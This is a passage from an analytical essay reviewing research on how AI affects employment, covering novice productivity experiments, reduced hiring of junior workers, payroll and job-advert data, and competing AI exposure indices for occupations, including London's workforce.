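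Among the best fifth of agents, ratings fell with the assistant and more customers had to return. Taobao's agents handle several chats at once, and Ni and colleagues found that top performers who used the assistant stayed away from each chat for longer, which suggests that it disrupted a routine that had worked well. So the gap between agents narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. An employer could reasonably conclude that the best agents should work without the assistant, which would widen the gap again somewhat.

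In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) conclude that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks, while results for complex tasks are mixed. More than 70 per cent of the experiments they reviewed tested simple tasks. They also warn that some of the novices' gains may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's answer unchanged. People who do this have not become experts, and their employers may soon question what they contribute.

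All these experiments tested old technology, and even Alibaba's assistant dates from 2023. The experiments show how early AI affected people who worked alongside it, but a much better model could give a novice better advice or do all of the novice's work.

### Evidence from harder tasks and freelance markets

On more complicated work, AI can be most helpful to people who already know what they are doing. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that workers gain more from it when they are familiar with the project and can judge their own abilities accurately. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in the experiment with management consultants, GPT-4 improved answers on some tasks but could worsen performance on tasks beyond its abilities. A consultant has to judge whether a suggestion suits the client, while a support agent can usually fall back on a standard procedure.

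Even highly trained people can use AI badly. Autor describes an experiment with radiologists in which the AI's predictions were at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the doctors'. Access to the AI did not improve their diagnoses, because they often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones. Autor concludes that doctors need training in how to use AI. That is probably right, but it also means AI can add to the expertise a job requires.

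These results matter more to Autor's argument than the larger number of favourable ones. He wants AI to help people with less training make difficult decisions with serious consequences, and tasks such as replying to a customer about a late parcel are a poor test of whether it can.

Freelance markets give some idea of what happens outside experiments, where clients can stop hiring. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for freelance work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for AI-related work rose. The reviewers find only mild evidence in such online data that demand for novices fell. But they report that studies using surveys, platforms' payment records or administrative data found a larger fall in novice jobs in work that AI complements. Payroll records raise a similar worry about young employees. Freelancers often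 sell one self-contained task, so they are easier to replace than employees who also deal with colleagues and customers. Still, if AI made novices nearly as good as experts, one might expect clients to hire more of them, since they charge less.

### Whether a better novice earns more

An agent who resolves 30 per cent more problems may not get a raise. Suppose experienced agents earn $24 an hour and beginners $18, and AI lets beginners match the experienced agents within a few weeks. If beginners are hard to find, they can ask for close to $24. If plenty of people would take the job for $18, the company can fill each vacancy at that wage and has no reason to pay anybody much more. In that case, AI makes the agents' performance more equal without creating middle-wage jobs.

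Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe wages, the demand for labour or the kinds of people the company hired, so their study cannot show which of these happened. They did find that fewer new agents quit and that customers treated agents more politely, which suggests that the job improved whether or not it paid better.

Navigation apps are a discouraging precedent. They reduced the knowledge that taxi drivers need, and the number of drivers rose while their wages fell, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2025) summary of Autor and Thompson's research. London's cab drivers had spent years memorising the city's streets, and Autor agrees that the apps made this expertise economically superfluous.

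Autor and Thompson argue that easier entry to an occupation can benefit the wider workforce, as well as patients and clients who pay less, even though it lowers the pay of people already in the occupation. Whether it restores middle-wage work depends on where pay settles. If an occupation's pay falls from $45 an hour to $28, a former cashier who earned $16 gains $12 an hour by entering it, and the economy has a new middle-wage job. If pay falls to $17, the cashier gains only $1 an hour and the low-wage tier has grown. Inventory clerks were closer to the second case.

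Autor's main reason to expect the better outcome is that AI, like other tools, is most useful to people who already know something about the work. An electrician can learn from a YouTube video how to replace an unusual fuse box, but Autor imagines risking a shock or a fire if he tried it himself with the same video. Similarly, an experienced medical worker might use AI to fit an unfamiliar catheter, while an untrained person would be in trouble if something went wrong. If he is right, the need for training will limit how many people can enter these jobs and keep their pay above the bottom of the scale.

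But that reply makes the argument less promising for the people it is meant to help. The more training a job requires, the better it is likely to pay, and the fewer former clerks and cleaners can get it. Nurse practitioners earn $125,900 partly because the job requires a master's degree and a licence, which keeps others out. A broad middle tier would need jobs that require perhaps a year or two of affordable training, and licensing rules that let people with that training do part of an expert's work. Governments and professional associations would have more say over this than AI developers.

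Strong demand would also help. Autor thinks demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless", and ageing countries will be short of workers, so many people could enter these fields before pay fell much. He accepts that other fields will shrink as they become more productive, as American farming did when its share of employment fell from about 35 per cent in 1900 to about 1 per cent in 2022. His argument is good for health care but poor for customer support, since few people would make more complaints just because companies could handle them cheaply.

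### If AI can do the work without the novice

An assistant that drafts replies for a human agent is close to one that sends them itself. On Taobao, customers already talk to a chatbot first and reach a human agent only if it cannot help them. As the chatbot improves, fewer customers will need an agent, no matter how much the agent's own assistant improves.

Autor and Thompson note that teams of people and computers briefly played better chess and Go than either could alone, but AI soon outplayed the teams. They write that a similar trajectory "may now be unfolding in customer service roles". This concession is significant because customer support provided much of the evidence that AI helps weaker workers.

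Jobs that combine judgement with physical work should last longer. If AI makes the diagnosis without help, a nurse still has to examine the patient and carry out the treatment, which takes training that most people lack. The job could therefore stay mid-wage even if the nurse no longer made many decisions. Autor wrote in 2024 that robots able to do this kind of work in unpredictable surroundings were still distant, and cited the slow progress of driverless cars. That evidence now looks dated, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. But treating a frightened patient is much harder for a robot than driving.

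Finally, Autor and Thompson reply that AI will create kinds of expertise nobody has thought of yet. In 2018, about 60 per cent of Americans worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940. However, new expertise usually benefits different people from those who lost the old kind, and Autor and Thompson admit that it may not arrive quickly enough. They are highly confident that most adults will still have jobs much like today's in 2030, but less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also take seriously a future in which human labour is no longer scarce, and propose insuring against it by giving everyone a stake in productive assets from birth.

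New professions have grown slowly. The first nurse practitioners trained in the 1960s, and in 2011 the United States still had only about 81,000. If AI could do most office work alone within ten or fifteen years, a new tier of AI-assisted workers would have to grow far faster than nurse practitioners did to give many people a career.

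## The view that AI divides junior from senior workers

Autor hopes that AI will let people with less training do part of an expert's work. Recent American data suggest that firms are instead keeping their experts and hiring fewer beginners. In this pattern, an experienced accountant keeps a good job, while a graduate the same firm would once have hired has to look elsewhere. AI would then divide people within an occupation, whereas Sassen, Kinder and the economists who study computerisation describe a gap between occupations.

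### Textbook knowledge and experience

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, offer a possible explanation based on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down and taught, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as a sense of which client is about to complain. AI models are trained largely on text, so they can reproduce a great deal of codified knowledge. New graduates have little tacit knowledge, so AI competes with them, while senior colleagues, who have more, can use AI to work faster.

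This seems to conflict with the experiments in which AI helped novices most. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, show how both can be true. Suppose a law firm needs 100 hours of simple work a week from its juniors. AI takes over 40 of those hours and lets the juniors do the other 60 hours' work in 30. Each junior is now twice as productive, but the firm needs fewer of them unless it can fill the 70 hours this frees with new work or work that seniors used to do. In job advertisements from firms that adopted AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that tasks AI can do were disappearing from junior posts, with little sign of senior tasks moving down to replace them.

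Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, rated the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements and found that senior posts were more exposed to AI than junior ones. The argument therefore has to rest on how people use AI, rather than on how many of their tasks it can do. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that users of Anthropic's model Claude tend to hand over tasks typical of junior jobs completely, but to work with the model on tasks typical of senior ones.

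### Ide and Talamàs's model of workers and solvers

Ide and Talamàs (2023), however, argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI also acquires the tacit knowledge that workers gain from experience, because it learns from examples. In their model, beginners' prospects depend on how much AI knows and whether it can work alone.

The model describes firms in which junior staff pass hard problems upwards:

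1. Each person has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is also the share of problems they can solve alone.
2. Less knowledgeable people become "workers", who try each problem first. More knowledgeable people become "solvers", who help when a worker is stuck.
3. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer.

One solver can therefore support

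n = 1/(h(1 − z))

workers. If h is 0.5 and each worker can solve half of all problems, the solver can support four. With a solver who can handle 90 per cent of problems, the team solves 4 × 0.9, or 3.6, in the time each worker needs for one. The same five people working separately would solve only 2.9.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can be a worker or a solver, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice. For their illustrations they set h at 0.5 and spread people evenly across the scale of knowledge. With those values, their formulas give the following incomes, where 1 is the value of one solved problem:

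| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% of problems | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice-only AI that solves 85% of problems | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts beginners because the best solvers switch to supervising AI, since it is cheap and never in short supply. The least knowledgeable worker's adviser could solve 76 per cent of problems before AI, but only 53 per cent afterwards. Beginners gain from autonomous AI only once it can solve about 71 per cent of problems, because it is then a good adviser. People whose knowledge equals AI's are always worse off. When AI solves 85 per cent of problems, incomes therefore rise at both ends of the scale and fall for mid-ranking experts,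 which looks a little like polarisation.

This helps to reconcile the experiments on novices with the hiring figures. The experiments mostly tested AI that gave advice. But after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell sharply while those for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs take this as a sign that firms saw AI as a basic co-worker. AI has since become more autonomous. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) analysed about two quadrillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from the service OpenRouter. More than half came from AI agents.

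The model is too optimistic about beginners for two reasons. First, it assumes there is always enough work for everybody. In an extension without that assumption, everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed. Second, it treats each person's knowledge as fixed, so it leaves out what beginners lose when they miss the chance to learn.

### American payroll data

The best-known evidence for a split by seniority comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. They also tracked experienced workers in the same occupations as a check, since a general slump in those occupations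 should hurt them as well.

The August 2026 version of the study reports six findings:

1. AI has not caused widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
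3. The gap has widened, from 15 per cent in July 2025.
4. Employers are hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young people are not leaving those jobs in greater numbers.
5. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. Where they use it mainly as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.
6. Base pay has hardly changed.

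The 19 per cent is a gap between two groups of occupations, and is easy to misread as a fall in employment. Employment of young people fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If each group had started with 1,000 young workers, the exposed jobs would now have 890 and the others 1,100, a shortfall of 19 per cent. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent.

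The fifth finding is the study's best evidence that AI is involved. Each standard deviation of extra automation goes with about 10 per cent lower employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the link weakens steadily with age. A general shortage of office jobs would not obviously produce that pattern. The finding on pay is weaker because base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly exposed professions.

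Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested their explanation about codified knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on such knowledge, while experienced workers did better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for experienced workers remained statistically significant, but the result for young people did not.

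Experience also seems to protect people less in jobs that do not require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers are graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to 30. The average decline was steeper for young women than for young men, because more of the women worked in shrinking occupations.

### How far the payroll figures can be trusted

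Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results "early, descriptive indicators" and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge three problems.

Education is the most important other factor to account for. AI-exposed occupations employ many graduates, so anything that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. In the study's main comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves this fall to 9 points. In a second sample, the adjusted fall is only 6 points, which is not statistically significant. However, the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect if AI replaces what graduates learn at university.

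During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, which was roughly gone by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain them.

ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in ADP's payroll data. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs did well in the government survey. The payroll figures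 are therefore a fair guide to banks and software firms but probably exaggerate what has happened to young people in general.

### Hiring at firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations, using the online CVs of about 65 million American workers. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its work, and 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so by March 2025. In early 2023, junior employment at these firms began to fall relative to other firms, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower. Senior employment kept growing on its earlier trend. Most of the relative fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring, and slightly more juniors than before were promoted.

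Simple replacement does not easily explain the timing, because the AI of early 2023 could do little work unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, a firm that overestimated AI could start hiring again. AI has improved since then, so many of those firms may have been right about what it would do but expected it too soon.

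Firms that adopt AI also differ from firms that do not, which can badly distort comparisons between them. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 large firms that used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. Firms that later bought its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, had expanded unusually fast in 2021. A simple comparison of these firms with the others before and after ChatGPT's release therefore suggests either that AI cut technical hiring by 10 per cent or that it raised the number of technical staff by 7 per cent, depending on which is measured.

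Raymond and Dillon got round this by using the date on which each firm was scheduled to review its GitHub contract, which was set before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. Buying Copilot at a review was easier than starting a separate purchase, so firms with early reviews tended to adopt it sooner, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and was hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers.

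Since the review changed the decision of only about a fifth of firms, the effect on those firms must have been much larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 per cent, with a wide margin of error, from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent. The pattern within firms is clearer. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 per cent. Hiring of experienced engineers held steady, though firms asked them for more experience. Junior hiring did not fall in technical jobs that involve little coding, and layoffs did not increase.

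This is the strongest evidence so far that AI itself reduces the hiring of beginners, but it covers one tool, used in one kind of work at large firms. It is also a problem for the model of Ide and Talamàs, who give GitHub Copilot as an example of AI that only advises and so should help the less knowledgeable. One likely reason is that senior engineers used Copilot to do the coding they had previously delegated. The model also does not allow for a firm running out of code it wants written.

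Figures for the whole American workforce also suggest that AI is affecting employment through hiring. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), a conference paper by the Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo, finds that since the arrival of large language models, the chance of finding a job has fallen most for workers in exposed occupations and AI-adopting industries. Their risk of losing a job has changed about as much as everyone else's. They still have lower unemployment than other workers because they lose their jobs less often to begin with. Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that AI has raised the unemployment rate the economy tends towards by about 0.2 percentage points. They also see signs that hiring has recently begun to recover.

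### Interest rates as a rival explanation

Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American share prices rise by more than 70 per cent after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30 per cent. Many people attributed this to AI, but the US central bank had begun to raise interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing also makes firms hire less.

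A Brookings research review describes work by the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet that supports this explanation. They found that job advertisements fell more in AI-exposed occupations, but that the decline began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Raymond and Dillon similarly found that technical hiring started to fall in March 2022, and they estimate that the general slump accounts for at least half of the drop after 2022.

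Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than what followed, because the gap in the payroll data kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. Their estimate barely changes when they account for that sensitivity, although their measure of it may not capture how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that junior staff at AI-adopting firms were unusually sensitive to interest rates.

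In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal point out that after Brynjolfsson and colleagues added further controls, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. They think other causes probably explain what happened around 2022, but that AI is a more plausible cause of the later decline because by then it had improved and more firms used it. Remote work may also have contributed, because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet.

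### Studies that find little or no effect

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of AI to records of their jobs and pay. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed people's tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard first called the paper "Large language models, small labor market effects". A March 2026 revision, cited in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), has the less reassuring title "Still waters, rapid currents".

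The Danish result is good evidence against large effects on workers as a whole. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because most of the American evidence also points to fewer new hires rather than job losses among existing workers. Even in the American payroll data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of workers, so a large change among them barely changes the average.

Unemployment figures challenge this view more directly. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of American workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Recent graduates' unemployment did reach 5.6 per cent in early 2026, 1.6 points higher than three years before. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in the summer of 2026, when that year's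 graduates were looking for work, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

Hiring for exposed jobs can fall while unemployment stays steady if young people find other work, as when a graduate who fails to become an analyst takes a job in a shop. Young people's employment grew by 10 per cent in less exposed occupations, which fits this explanation, but the payroll data do not show whether the same people moved. The unemployment rate also excludes those who stay on at university. In *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article from late November, Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

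Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and any claim of harm to particular groups premature. That was a reasonable judgement of studies that compared exposed and unexposed occupations, which differ in many other ways. Now that Raymond and Dillon have published their results, it looks too cautious for junior programmers, though it still seems about right for young lawyers, accountants and customer service staff.

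### What a split by seniority means for Sassen's two tiers

Junior and senior accountants have the same occupation, and the juniors expect to become seniors, whereas Sassen's bankers and cleaners have different occupations with no promotion from one to the other. The usual tests for polarisation could therefore miss a split between juniors and seniors completely. Suppose an accounting firm has 30 juniors who earn $50,000 and 70 seniors who earn $100,000, then cuts the juniors to 15 and increases the seniors to 80. It would employ five fewer accountants and their average pay would rise from $85,000 to about $92,000, which would look like professionalisation in the statistics.

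A split between junior and senior workers would also leave much of Sassen's mechanism intact. Senior professionals are the most likely to hire nannies and eat in expensive restaurants, so their demand for low-paid services could continue even if firms hired very few graduates. This view differs from the prediction that AI will impoverish professionals in general, because the high-wage tier would stay rich but become harder to enter.

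Sassen described the loss of promotion ladders, but mainly for people such as stock clerks, who could no longer work their way up from the bottom. AI may now be removing the lower rungs inside the professions. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that leading technology companies in South Korea have stopped recruiting new software engineers in annual groups and now hire experienced people as they need them. It also reports that only 4.4 per cent of job advertisements in the industry were for beginners. Causes other than AI may also have contributed. In the United States, entry-level advertisements on the jobs site Indeed fell by 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, while those for senior posts rose by 14.7 per cent, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Beginners also had to compete with people who had more than ten years' experience, the largest group applying for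 the entry-level jobs.

Sassen's two tiers can persist indefinitely, but a profession that stops recruiting juniors will eventually run out of seniors. If careers last 40 years and a profession halves its recruitment for ten years, it will end up with an eighth fewer members than otherwise. Experienced people would then become scarcer and better paid, unless AI could also do their work. Each firm still has a reason to let its competitors train juniors, because juniors can leave once they have learned the job.

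Employers might keep more beginners if they gave them harder work. In a survey experiment described in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI in place of a new junior employee when the tasks were complex. But the experiment measured only what managers said they would do, and their answers could change as AI improves.

The split by seniority could also add to the split between occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger note that early earnings strongly influence lifetime earnings, so a graduate who starts in a worse job may never catch up. In the least exposed fifth of occupations in the payroll data, men work mostly in manual jobs and women in cleaning and health care. Some of these jobs pay well, and others belong to Sassen's low-wage tier. If graduates who cannot enter a profession end up in the low-wage jobs, occupations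 will polarise as she described, but some of the people at the bottom will have degrees.

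## Which jobs AI can replace in practice

Kinder fears for clerks' jobs, Korinek and Suh's scenarios include professionals, and the hiring data suggest that beginners are at risk. One way to test these views is to check which tasks in each occupation AI can do. Most recent studies of this kind give some form of desk work the highest exposure scores, but they differ on whether clerks or professionals come first. A high score doesn't show whether an employer could manage without the worker.

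### How a task list becomes a score

Most exposure measures start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of about 900 occupations. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use the same scale and weight each task by the time it takes:

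exposure = sum of (share of working time × task score)

A payroll clerk's score might look like this, with invented figures:

| Task | Share of time | Task score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering emails from staff about their pay | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Checking time sheets and entering them in the payroll system | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Settling disputes with managers in person | 20% | 0 | 0 |
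| Whole job | 100% | | 0.55 |

The 0.55 is neither the chance that the clerk will lose the job nor the share of the job that will disappear. It also depends on a convention about how much credit to give for software that the firm does not have. Giving no credit would lower the score for the time sheets to 0 and for the whole job to 0.30, while giving full credit would raise the job's score to 0.80.

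Anthropic's measure counts what people already do with its model Claude. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) includes a task only if it appears often enough in work-related use, and gives automated use full weight and assistance half. If a payroll clerk used Claude only for help with emails, their score would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The same clerk can therefore score anything from 0.15 to 0.80, even if everyone agrees on what AI can do.

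The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, published a 2025 index of how far AI could automate each task in a job. Researchers surveyed about 1,640 workers, had experts review many of the answers, and used two language models to extend the judgements to almost 30,000 tasks. They looked at the average score and the spread of scores within each occupation. If all of a clerk's tasks score about 0.6, the job is a candidate for automation. A job with half its tasks at 0.9 and half at 0.3 has the same average, but still needs a person for the lower-scoring tasks.

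### What the main measures rank highest

The ILO's researchers rank clerical jobs as the most exposed to AI. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2025) reports that in the earlier version of their exposure index, clerical work was the only broad group with high exposure, and women were more than twice as likely as men to have jobs that AI could automate. The 2025 revision lowered the scores of several clerical tasks and raised those of some professional and technical tasks, but the gap between the sexes remained. In high-income countries, the index rates 9.6 per cent of women's jobs and 3.5 per cent of men's as exposed to automation, according to *ILO working paper*, a note from the European University Institute.

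Eloundou and colleagues' scores are similar for both groups. Massenkoff and McCrory use them to calculate that language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs and 90 per cent in office and administrative jobs.

Actual use of Claude also spans both clerical and professional work. Programmers come first, with 74.5 per cent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives with 70.1 per cent and data entry workers with 67.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. The most exposed quarter of workers earn 47 per cent more than those with no exposure, are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree and are 16 percentage points more likely to be women. But the unexposed group includes cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, so the pay gap is weak evidence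 about clerks and professionals. Claude is especially popular for coding, which helps to explain why programmers lead the list.

Mouchel and colleagues' index, from November 2026, shows exposure more concentrated among professionals. They gave seven AI models recent news and research about each task before asking for a rating, then adjusted the results to fit Claude's usage. Paralegals score 0.86, compared with 0.53 in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, and market research analysts score 0.89, compared with 0.50. General paediatricians score 0.05, down from 0.48. Average exposure was 0.42 among the best-paid fifth of American workers and 0.09 among the worst-paid fifth. The adjustment pulls scores towards the kinds of work Claude's users do, but exposure rises clearly with pay even without the adjustment.

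Two other measures are meant to capture more than what AI can do now. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how well AI could learn tasks through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Exposure peaks in the eighth of ten pay groups and at mid-level seniority, then falls among executives. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scores tasks on features such as how much data exists about them and how much they rely on unwritten knowledge. Management, science and engineering score highest.

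| Measure | What raises a job's score | Jobs with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | AI could automate most of its tasks | Clerical work |
| Eloundou and colleagues | AI could halve the time its tasks take | Computing, mathematics and office work |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | People already use Claude for its tasks | Programming, customer service and data entry |
| Mouchel and colleagues | Recent evidence suggests AI could halve the time | Legal, financial and analytical work |
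| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | AI could learn its tasks through trial and reward | Fairly well-paid, mid-level jobs |
| Schaal | Its tasks have features that suit automation | Management, science and engineering |

### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measures. A lawyer who can use AI to draft contracts in half the time is highly exposed by Eloundou and colleagues' definition. The ILO's method gives more weight to the work the lawyer still has to do, such as advising the client.

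The weight given to tasks that need additional software matters almost as much. Eloundou and colleagues classed 41 per cent of tasks as needing additional software or the ability to process images, while the models used by Mouchel and colleagues classed only 12 to 24 per cent that way. On the older scores, 5.5 million Americans work in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if such tasks get no weight, 36.2 million if they get half weight and 74.1 million if they get full weight. Mouchel and colleagues say no data can settle which weight is right. That is true of a forecast, but a survey of employers could at least show how many already have the software.

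Some researchers, including Felten, Raj and Seamans, score human abilities instead of tasks. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares six measures and finds that theirs has the strongest link with salaries. Their method gives a lot of weight to verbal and explanatory abilities, so lawyers and teachers score highly. But teachers also have to keep order in a class of 30 children, which an AI model that explains fractions well cannot necessarily do.

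As the technology has changed, estimated exposure has shifted from lower-paid to higher-paid work. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), an ILO research brief, reports a correlation with wages of −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's estimates of computerisation, which predate modern language models, and 0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, found a similar reversal after using AI to break work into 15,817 small steps. Physical work with tools was most exposed on Frey and Osborne's estimates and is least exposed now, while planning and design have become more exposed.

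Even the ILO's 2023 index, which ranks clerks as the most exposed to AI, correlates positively with wages (0.28). Badly paid manual jobs score low, so average exposure can rise with pay even though clerks are more exposed than professionals. The finding that AI affects better-paid workers more is therefore compatible with Kinder's prediction.

### London's exposed workers

*London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026) applied the ILO's 2025 index to people who work in London. At least 46 per cent of them, almost 2.4 million, have jobs with some exposure, compared with 38 per cent across the United Kingdom.

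About 313,000 people, or 6 per cent of London's workers, are in the highest of four levels of exposure to AI. Almost nine in ten of them do administrative work. Another 748,000 are in the next level, which includes accountants, programmers and financial analysts as well as secretaries. In finance and in information and communication, 77 per cent of workers have some exposure. These industries include much of the specialised business that Sassen thought made London a global city.

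In London, women hold almost 60 per cent of the most exposed jobs but only 45 per cent of all jobs. Some 51 per cent of graduates have some exposure, which is above average, but only 5 per cent are in the top level, compared with 9 per cent of people whose highest qualifications are A-levels, the exams taken at about 18.

The most exposed administrative jobs generally fall between the 10th and 30th percentiles of London's pay distribution, while many exposed professionals are between the 70th and 90th. This complicates the comparison with Sassen, because a researcher who sorted London's jobs by pay might count many clerks as low-wage workers. If AI then removed their jobs and professional employment kept growing, the result would look like professionalisation. But in the comparison of British cities by Oesch and colleagues, clerks earned clearly more than service workers, so the same losses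 would appear in the middle.

Some of the London ratings are hard to accept. Solicitors have "limited exposure", the same category as carpenters, and legal associate professionals are only one level higher. Mouchel and colleagues rate paralegals at 0.86. The ILO's scores reflect AI in early 2025 and weight every task in an occupation equally. Dwan-O'Reilly expects better AI to change the scale and speed of the effects more than the broad ranking. That may hold for clerks and carpenters, but it seems doubtful for lawyers, who do so much reading and drafting.

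### Tests of AI on professional work

AI can do some of the hardest parts of professional jobs. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2025) reports a test of Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and a group of doctors on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both could ask questions and order tests. The AI diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for the doctors, who had to work without reference materials.

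Those conditions exaggerate the AI's lead, because a doctor with a very unusual case would normally look things up or ask a specialist. Simulated patients also do not need anyone to feel for a swollen abdomen or notice that they are hiding how much they drink. The study is strong evidence that AI can diagnose from the information it receives, but weaker evidence that it could run a clinic.

Trials with programmers resemble ordinary work more closely. Dwan-O'Reilly reports that coding assistants often speed up repetitive or clearly defined tasks by about 25 per cent or more, but that experienced developers can lose time on complex tasks because they have to review and correct poor output. The trials date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may need less correction.

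What AI's code is worth to an employer depends on the cost of checking it. If a programmer checks every change and rewrites the failures from scratch, the average time per change is

r + (1 − p) × w

where r is the time to check a change, w is the time to write one and p is the share that pass. AI saves time only if r is less than p × w. If half of the changes pass and w is four hours, checking has to take less than two hours. If it takes one hour, the average falls from four hours to three. If p rises to 0.9, the average falls to 1.4 hours, but it cannot fall below one hour while somebody checks everything.

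It is harder to judge which jobs AI can replace from tests that cover many professions. Dwan-O'Reilly cites one by Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), *GDPval*, in which leading models produced expert-quality work on a significant share of professional tasks. But the tasks were digital, self-contained and precisely specified, whereas an accountant's client may hand over incomplete records and be unsure what to ask for.

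### Licences, liability and the wish for a person

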